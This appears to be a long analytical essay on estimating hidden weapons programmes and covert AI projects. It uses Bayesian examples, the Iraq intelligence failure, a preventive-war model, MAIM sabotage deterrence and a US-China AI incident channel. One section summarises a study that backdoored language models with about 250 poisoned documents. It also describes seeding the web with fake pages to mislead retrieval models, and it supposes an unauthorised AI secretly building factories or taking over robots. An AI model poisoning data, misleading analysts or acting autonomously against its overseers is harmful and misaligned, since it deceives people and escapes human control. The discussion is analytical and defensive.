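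Satellite images seemed to show more activity at suspected chemical sites. The Silberman–Robb commission pointed out that the United States had also begun photographing those sites more often, which could explain some of the increase. Twice as many photographs will show about twice as many lorries, even if traffic has not changed.

In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the estimate's main judgements were overstated or lacked support in the underlying intelligence. It found that analysts had explained away missing evidence as Iraqi concealment, and it blamed a shared assumption that the weapons existed. The Silberman–Robb commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. It found no sign that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but acknowledged that they had worked in a climate that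 discouraged doubt. Neither inquiry examined how political leaders had used the intelligence.

Some suspicion was reasonable. Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme before 1991, and according to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam Hussein wanted Iran to believe that he might still have banned weapons. Suppose an analyst had started with a 60% probability that Iraq still had them. Three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would have raised that to 98%. If all three came from one man whom no American analyst had questioned, a combined ratio of 1.5 might be fairer, which would give 69%. United Nations inspectors then made more than 700 visits between November 2002 and March 2003 without finding a stockpile. If they had a 50% chance of finding any stockpile that existed, the probability should have fallen to about 53%.

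These numbers are invented, but they fit the political scientist Robert Jervis's view of the case. He argued that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without necessarily leading them to conclude that Iraq had no weapons.

### Errors in other nuclear estimates

Intelligence agencies overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes, but they have also made the opposite mistake. *Misestimation* (2014), by Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, examined American estimates of foreign nuclear programmes and the possible reasons for their errors. It found that the United States overestimated some programmes and underestimated or missed others. An analyst therefore can't correct for past mistakes just by raising or lowering every estimate.

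Some underestimates were large. On 20 September 1949, the CIA gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet nuclear bomb. The Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. An error of nearly four years would be worse when estimating an industry that doubled every year, because the industry would be almost 16 times as large as expected.

American analysts made a different mistake about China. In August 1964, satellite photographs showed that a test site in western China could be ready in about two months. The analysts still thought a test that year was unlikely because they believed China didn't have enough plutonium. China tested a uranium bomb that October. The analysts had given good photographic evidence too little weight because they assumed the bomb would use plutonium. Analysts could make a similar error with drones if they decide that a builder can't be producing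 them because it hasn't bought enough of one kind of camera.

### A hidden AI project in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes the Plan A scenario in detail, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, an agreement between the United States and China postpones superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. A supplement on covert projects estimates how much computing power China could keep out of the agreement if it tried.

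Most AI chips are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of chip companies. Astral Codex Ten says both governments would then move the chips to licensed sites that the other side could audit, and send auditors to chip factories to check where new chips went. By its figures, 1.5% of chips would still be missing.

The supplement estimates, with 80% confidence, that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement and both governments were competent. The 98.5% figure is slightly more pessimistic than the top of this range. The range covers only what China could take without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence" of a violation. American analysts might still have plenty of ambiguous evidence, such as a missing shipment or a talkative engineer,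 and would have to weigh it as in the scooter example.

Epoch AI's estimate of chip smuggling is a useful check on the supplement's range. Epoch AI found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but its median estimate of the true total was 660,000. The difference, about 360,000, is roughly 1.8% of the 20.2 million chips in the world count described earlier, a little above the supplement's range. But many of those chips disappeared under weak export controls, and some might turn up once two governments were searching company records together.

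*AI 2040* also imagines a Chinese project hidden under a hydroelectric dam. According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario's Chinese branch assumes about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. At the power use of today's data centres, the project would need about 500 MW. That is about 2% of the capacity of China's Three Gorges Dam, so a large dam could supply it without a new power line. The project's heat would warm a river carrying 1,000 cubic metres a second by little more than 0.1°C, which natural variation would hide. Thermal images and grid records would therefore be unlikely to reveal such a site, but deliveries, digging and staff might.

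The AI Futures Project nevertheless expects the hidden project to fail, mainly because it would have so little computing power. AI research done in the open would use about half of the 200 million H100-equivalents, 200 times what the hidden project would have. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with 1.5% of the computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox give a similar argument in their summary of an interview with the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, and say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

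In the scenario, lie detectors and privacy-preserving audits make both sides very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Neither technology is reliable enough for that today. The AI Futures Project thinks searchers would very likely detect a project of that size even without them, but it is less sure of this.

Suppose that, without these technologies, a hidden project had an independent 15% chance of being detected each year. Searchers would then have an 80% chance of finding it within ten years. If the chance of a false alarm over the decade were 5%, ten years without an alarm would lower a 5% prior probability that a project exists to about 1%, as in the earlier example, but would lower a 50% prior only to 17%.

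### Objections to the estimate

Commenters under the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about that prior. One thought governments frightened enough to sign the agreement would not attempt a secret project, and that if one did, espionage would have a better than 70% chance of exposing it. Another replied that each government would still gain from having a stronger AI than its rival, so fear alone would not stop it from cheating. The second argument is more convincing, since the Soviet Union began a huge secret biological weapons programme soon after signing a treaty banning them. A careful government should probably assume that its rival will at least consider cheating.

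Another commenter asked why the hidden project would need more than ten years to finish what open laboratories had been about to do in one. Under the plan, AI developers have to publish their research methods, which the hidden project could copy. The AI Futures Project answered that the hidden project could copy ideas but not chips, and that the plan is designed to make progress depend on chips. This answer holds only while advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power. A third critic expected researchers to find much more efficient methods that would run on modest hardware. If they did, the hidden project might need no more than the 1.5% of chips that had not been found.

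One commenter believed that most AI chips fail after about five years, so a secret project lasting ten years would need replacements. If that is right, the project would have to keep diverting new chips from heavily audited factories, which would give searchers more than one chance to notice.

### When the target is a network of factories

The supplement's percentages would be far too large for detecting a drone industry. The world has about 5 million industrial robots, so missing 1.5% of them would leave 75,000 unaccounted for. At 50 robots per plant, those robots could equip 1,500 drone plants, more than 20 times the 64 that shifted the balance of power in earlier examples. Searchers would have to locate more than 99.9% of the world's robots to rule out 64 hidden plants by counting.

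Searchers also would not have ten years, because a factory network that doubled yearly would grow from one plant to 64 in six. A hidden data centre without new chips, by contrast, falls further behind the open laboratories every year. If searchers had a 15% chance of finding the network in the first year, finding nothing that year would lower a 5% probability that it exists only to about 4.3%. The network could therefore be large enough to matter before the lack of evidence became reassuring.

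The evidence from each workshop would also be weaker. Suppose analysts find 20 workshops with slightly unusual deliveries, and the pattern at each has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If the clues are independent, together they raise the probability of a hidden network from 5% to 67%. If a seasonal rise in toy sales explains all 20, they count as one clue, and the probability is about 6%. Before combining the clues, analysts should look for an innocent cause that could affect every site.

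A large civilian robot industry would make secret military production harder to detect. A commenter on Plan A argued that a secret AI trying to build robots and drones would be easy to notice in a world with few advanced robots, but could take over existing ones in a world full of them. Under the plan, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, governments would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones monitored by all parties, which would partly address this problem. An automated factory outside a zone would then be much stronger evidence of a violation than it is now, although a builder could still misuse a factory inside one.

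### AI tools for testing claims

AI can help analysts by checking whether a claim is physically possible. DARPA, the American defence department's research agency, has a programme called SciFy (Scientific Feasibility) to develop software that assesses whether scientific claims are feasible. It was not designed to find secret factories, but similar software could test claims about them from informants or stolen files.

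Suppose a stolen file describes a workshop of 2,000 square metres where 50 robots make 200,000 drones a month. That allows nearly 11 minutes of robot time per drone, which might be enough. If each boxed drone takes up 20 litres, a month's output would cover the entire floor to a depth of two metres and fill about 50 large lorries. If images show only nine such lorries a month, the workshop can't be shipping more than about 36,000 drones. Software could run hundreds of these checks on a long file and show analysts which figures conflict.

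A feasible claim may still be false. A forger with the same software would change an infeasible 200,000 to a feasible 2,000, and the file would pass. Feasibility checks are therefore better at exposing careless fakes and exaggerations than at confirming that a document is genuine.

Software could also look for reports that share an origin, for example by finding the same unusual details in supposedly separate accounts. This would have been useful before the Iraq war. In 2004, the CIA's head of analysis told her staff that analysts had sometimes mistaken one source, described in different ways, for several. But the software would need the sources' identities, which intelligence services restrict to protect lives. One service could let another run the comparison without revealing names, but would then have to trust the result.

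### When every analyst uses the same model

Agreement among analysts is weaker evidence if they rely on the same AI model. Suppose five analysts judge a forged document, and each has a 10% chance of believing it is real. If their errors are independent, there is less than a 1% chance that a majority will be fooled. If all five instead accept the answer of a single model with the same 10% error rate, there is a 10% chance that all of them will be fooled. Using different AI products may not solve this, because they can share an underlying model or much of their training data.

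An attacker can exploit the shared data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues added specially written documents to language models' training data. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the number needed did not grow noticeably with model size. The backdoor made the models produce gibberish in response to a particular phrase, which is much simpler than making a model dismiss evidence about one factory. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker may not need to control a large share of the training data.

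A model that searches the web or a database for its answers may be easier to mislead. There may be almost no pages about a small workshop, while thousands discuss a famous arms company. A builder who published 30 false news stories, customer reviews and job advertisements about the workshop could supply nearly everything the model found. Each analyst who asked about it would get the same false picture, apparently supported by 30 sources.

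Agencies can reduce the risk by having some analysts reach a judgement before they see the model's answer, and by using models trained on different data. They can also mix fake and genuine cases into ordinary work and record how often the model and its users get them right. But a builder with a copy of the model could rewrite a forged file until the model accepted it. So agencies would need to check important claims against evidence the builder can't edit on a computer, such as old satellite photographs, soil samples or the weight of a shipment.

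## Deciding what to do with a warning

In the scooter example, the evidence left a 24% chance that the firm was hiding an arms plant. Whether a government should act on that depends on how much harm the action would do if the firm was honest and how much it would prevent if the firm was guilty.

### The action threshold

Let C be the cost of acting on a false alarm (not capacity, as in the growth rule), and let B be the amount that acting on a true alarm saves. If the probability of guilt is p, acting has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It is better than doing nothing when

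p > C / (B + C)

If the benefit of responding to a real secret program (B) is three times the harm of responding to a false alarm (C), a government should respond only when the probability of a program is above 25%. That threshold falls to about 1% when C is a hundredth of B, and rises to 80% when C is four times B. Reversible steps that would do little harm if mistaken therefore need a much lower probability than military force does. Being able to reverse a step keeps C small. A government can't bring back people killed in a mistaken bombing, but if it wrongly stops a firm's imports, it can let them in again after a few months.

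B is usually smaller than the damage the hidden industry could do, because the response may fail. If a strike has a 50% chance of preventing $100 billion of damage, B is at most $50 billion, and any retaliation reduces it further.

A small step can also improve the next decision. Suppose a government privately asks the firm's home government for an explanation, and expects an evasive answer from 80% of guilty governments and 20% of honest ones. An evasive answer would raise the probability of guilt from 24% to 56%, and a full answer would lower it to about 7%. But honest governments also dislike questions about secret sites. If 60% of them would evade the question, an evasive answer would raise the probability only to about 30%.

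Asking takes time, and a government may not have enough if the industry is growing fast. While it waits for the answer, it can prepare a more expensive response, which shortens the delay in responding without committing it to anything.

### Debs and Monteiro's model

The threshold rule takes the builder's behaviour as given, but a builder decides whether to arm partly by guessing what its rival will do. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, modelled both decisions together. The basic version has four steps:

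1. The builder secretly decides whether to arm, which costs it k.
2. The rival watches for signs. If the builder is arming, the rival finds out with probability s. If the builder isn't arming, the rival sees nothing.
3. The rival either attacks, which stops the arming, or offers a division of whatever the two sides are disputing.
4. If the builder armed and the rival did not attack, the builder becomes stronger and gets a better deal in the next round.

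Two more quantities decide what happens. The builder's gain from arming, which is also the rival's loss, is

G = δ[w_T(1) − w_T(0)]

where w_T(0) and w_T(1) are the shares of the disputed prize that the builder could expect from a war before and after arming, and δ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The cost of a preventive war is

W = 1 − w_T(0) − w_D(0)

where w_D(0) is the share the rival could expect from fighting a builder that has not armed. The whole prize is worth 1, so W is the part that the war would destroy. The table simplifies the results that Debs and Monteiro (2016) prove in the article's revised appendix.

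| Condition in words | In symbols | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arming costs more than it gains | G < k | No arming, and peace |
| Arming pays, but a war to stop it would cost the rival more than accepting it | k < G < W | The builder arms, and the rival accepts it |
| Arming and preventive war would both pay, but detection is good | G > k, G > W and (1 − s)G ≤ k | No arming, and peace |
| Arming and preventive war would both pay, and detection is poor | G > W and (1 − s)G > k | Sometimes arming, sometimes war |

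With full transparency, s is 1. A builder that armed would lose k, and an attack would then destroy its new weapons, so it doesn't arm. The rival knows this, so it has no reason to attack. The threat deters the builder only because the rival would carry it out, which requires G to be greater than W.

With poor detection, arming is a gamble worth taking, so seeing nothing no longer reassures the rival. Neither side can then follow a fixed plan. If the builder always armed, the rival would always attack, and arming would be pointless. If the builder never armed, the rival would never attack, and arming would be safe. In the model, the builder arms with probability

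q = 1 / [s + (1 − s)G/W]

and a rival that has seen nothing keeps the peace with probability

r = k / [(1 − s)G]

Suppose G is $20 billion, W is $10 billion and k is $4 billion. The formulas then give these results.

| Chance of detecting arming | Chance that the builder arms | Chance of attack | Share of attacks on builders that aren't arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 77% | 41% |
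| 50% | 67% | 73% | 27% |
| 75% | 80% | 68% | 6% |
| 80% or more | 0% | 0% | None |

The attack rates are far too high to treat as forecasts. Better detection barely reduces the chance of war until detection reaches 80%, when both arming and war stop. Below that level, the builder arms more often as detection improves, because a rival that sees no sign of arming is more willing to trust that there is none.

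More effective attacks are also more often mistaken. In a longer version of the model, a successful attack stops the builder from arming for a set number of rounds. The longer this pause, the more worthwhile an attack is, so the rival will attack on weaker evidence. The builder arms less often, and more of the attacks hit states that were not arming. Debs and Monteiro's real-world example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which followed the mistaken judgement that Iraq possessed banned weapons.

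A rival could instead pay the builder not to arm. But the more it has to pay, the more attractive war becomes, because war would disarm the builder without payment. Debs and Monteiro show that such a bargain can fail even when both sides care a great deal about the future.

### How well the model fits a hidden industry

The chance of detection needed to keep the peace depends on the cost of arming. In the example, 80% is enough because arming costs a fifth of what it gains. If a government could convert its scooter factories for $0.2 billion instead of $4 billion, its rival would need a 99% chance of detecting the conversion. By making secret production cheaper, AI could make a previously safe chance of detection too low, even if the searchers' methods worked as well as before.

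The model has no false alarms, but most clues to a drone factory also fit innocent factories. Real rivals would therefore sometimes attack an innocent state because they mistook another kind of factory for a drone factory, and sometimes because they had seen no clues at all.

The example also has only one rival. Three rivals that each had an independent 50% chance of detecting a programme would together have an 88% chance, enough to keep the peace in the example if they shared what they found. But if each also had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 14%. Any one of the three could start a war by attacking, so the most nervous of them would decide whether there was one.

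Nuclear weapons raise W so much that a rival would normally tolerate the arming. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that this protection may weaken. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build, even without better robots. A country with a large AI lead could then afford enough satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors to destroy or stop a rival's nuclear forces. The rival would risk losing its whole deterrent, so G might exceed even a very large W.

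Pimpale is optimistic about the savings. In his example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. If it fell only tenfold, the interceptor would cost $1 million, the same as the missile it is meant to stop. He also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend 31–51% of their money on production and the rest on research and office work. Even if AI did all the research and office work for free, costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would require large savings in production too. But his warning doesn't depend entirely on these numbers. He points out that governments may put their missiles on higher alert if they merely believe their deterrent is in danger.

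An AI system acting without permission may have no government behind it, so there may be nobody to threaten or bargain with. The threat of losing a factory might not deter the system if it had copies of itself elsewhere. Stopping it might take only a police raid, though, and the government of the country where it was operating would usually want to help. But a foreign rival could mistake the system's factory for the government's and attack a state that had done nothing. Asking that government privately is therefore especially valuable when nobody knows who is building the factory.

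### Seven responses, from a question to an attack

In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival can only attack or make an offer. Real governments can take several steps between those two. This table uses invented costs and savings, in billions of dollars, to show how the threshold rises.

| Response | Cost if wrong | Saving if right | Threshold | Is it reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | 1 | 20 | 5% | Mostly |
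| Inspection demand | 4 | 40 | 9% | Mostly |
| Publication | 15 | 45 | 25% | No, though a government can apologise |
| Supply cut-off | 20 | 50 | 29% | Yes, after some lost trade |
| Matching build-up | 40 | 80 | 33% | Slowly |
| Sabotage | 80 | 80 | 50% | Partly |
| Attack | 400 | 100 | 80% | No |

At 24%, only a query or an inspection demand would be justified. A query costs little money but alerts the builder to the suspicion, which may give it time to move. The query also has to go to the right person, because if a faction is building the weapons, the official who receives it may be a member.

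Demanding an inspection adds pressure, since a refusal is itself a clue, but the accuser may have to reveal what it knows. Publishing the accusation can bring in outside investigators and other governments, but it can also make the accused country's leader too proud to back down, and it exposes the accuser to ridicule if the accusation is wrong.

A supply cut-off works best on a part that few firms sell. American controls on AI chips have been moving toward this kind of cut-off. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026. Such a rule could affect a builder that rents its computing, but not a drone workshop that already has five chips and a stock of motors.

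A government can match a suspected build-up without knowing where the hidden plants are. It can make more air defences, for example, whether the threat comes from one factory or 64. But if the warning was false, the other side may think the government is preparing to attack and actually start arming. The government may also be unable to afford to match a builder whose AI makes weapons much more cheaply.

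Sabotage can slow a programme without openly starting a war. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months. An AI-run industry might be more vulnerable to cyber sabotage than older industries, because workshops that run the same software share its faults. Keeping a separate, disconnected copy of the software at each site would make such an attack much harder.

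### What strikes on nuclear sites achieved

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, so the attack closed Iraq's most obvious route to plutonium. Whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb is disputed. Iraq would have found it hard to use the reactor for weapons without French technicians or international inspectors noticing. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack led Iraq to begin in earnest the secret programme that inspectors uncovered in 1991. That programme took a slower and more difficult route to a bomb. The attack may therefore have delayed the bomb but made Iraq's work on it harder to detect.

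Israel's 2007 attack on the Syrian reactor at Al Kibar was more clearly successful. Syria cleared the ruins and put up another building, and there is no public evidence that it restarted the project. The reactor was a single target, built with North Korean help that Syria could not easily replace. Israel also said nothing publicly for more than ten years, so Syria's president could avoid retaliating by denying that the reactor had existed. Inspectors never fully established what had happened at three other sites they suspected were linked to the reactor.

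The attacks on Iran in June 2025 did much more physical damage. Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026), a Reuters report, describes 12 days of Israeli and American bombing that destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. President Donald Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". An early American intelligence assessment, leaked that month, put the delay to Iran's programme at only a few months. The Pentagon later estimated up to two years.

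Nobody outside Iran can settle the argument, because the inspectors lost their access. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, but the bombing began the next day, when inspectors had planned to visit. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex where the IAEA thinks Iran also keeps much of its most highly enriched uranium. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) gives the last estimate of that stock as more than 440 kg enriched to 60%, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

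Attempts to restore inspections have failed so far. *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026) reported in June that inspectors expected to return under an interim deal between the United States and Iran, but by November they had not been back to any of the sites bombed in 2025. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026, according to *IAEA Believes Enriched Uranium Stockpiles Stored at Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The attackers evidently did not think the first had been enough.

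Iran was already building underground before the June 2025 strikes. Fordow was inside a mountain, Iran had declared the Isfahan plant, and digging at another mountain near Natanz had begun years earlier. But satellite images showed work near Natanz continuing after the strikes, and Iran now has stronger reasons to keep its remaining sites secret.

All three cases involved large, rare equipment. An attacker that destroyed 56 of 64 drone plants would leave eight. If the industry doubled every year, it would have 64 again in three years. If it doubled every three months, that would take nine months. Destroying half the plants would set the industry back by only one doubling time. The attacker would first have to find them all, and after a strike the builder would probably scatter the remaining plants.

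### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that rivals could prevent a dangerous AI project by threatening to disable it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and knowing this should deter each state from trying.

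The steps escalate from spying to covert tampering with training data or chips, then to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, and finally to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals could carry out these threats because the most advanced AI depends on large data centres that are easy to find and hard to protect. They also want governments to make the steps clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

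AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe reliably than the deterrence proposal assumes. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy West Point, questions whether governments would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* adds that the red lines are unclear and hard to monitor, and that sabotage may not stop progress.

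The proposal's partial answer is AI-assisted inspections that would reveal whether a project was keeping to agreed limits without exposing its secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, also defend the theory by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. They conclude that threats of sabotage are likely anyway, and that governments should try to make them stable. Their argument is persuasive about what governments will want to do, but it doesn't make a hidden project any easier to detect.

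Debs and Monteiro's model suggests that poor visibility would weaken the deterrent and, if states could hide their projects well enough, might also lead frightened rivals to sabotage harmless ones. MAIM is therefore safest where monitoring is already good, and inspections matter more to it than better cyberweapons.

The theory applies less well to factories than to data centres. A threat to disable a few enormous computing sites would do little to deter a builder whose 64 plants each need a handful of chips. Rivals might instead threaten something all the plants depend on, such as a military explosives factory, if they could find it.

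### The US–China incident channel

A government would normally want to question the suspected country before sabotaging or bombing anything. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents when Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, which also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

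The channel was still being set up in November, and there was no public confirmation that it was working by the time Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was meant to let either country promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, Global Times reports. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that the two leaders agreed on basic safety rules, but this still needs confirmation. They expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

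The main gap is the definition of an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in India's Tribune, contrasts this with the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which both understood what a nuclear incident was.

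Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with accidents such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers or a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need technical staff to run the system.

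One government could use a channel like this to ask the other about a factory run by an AI system acting without permission. Both governments would want to know about such a factory, and the question would not accuse either of them. Washington might say, for example, that several firms in one Chinese province seemed to be ordering drone parts under the control of a single AI system, and ask Beijing to investigate. The message could leave out the informants and intercepted traffic behind the suspicion. The two governments would have to agree beforehand that a suspicion counts as an incident and that the other side must reply within a set time.

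The channel is poorly suited to asking about the other government's secret weapons. China could reply that an arms factory is not an AI incident, and asking would reveal that the United States was watching the factory. Military crisis lines would suit that conversation better, and ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on those.
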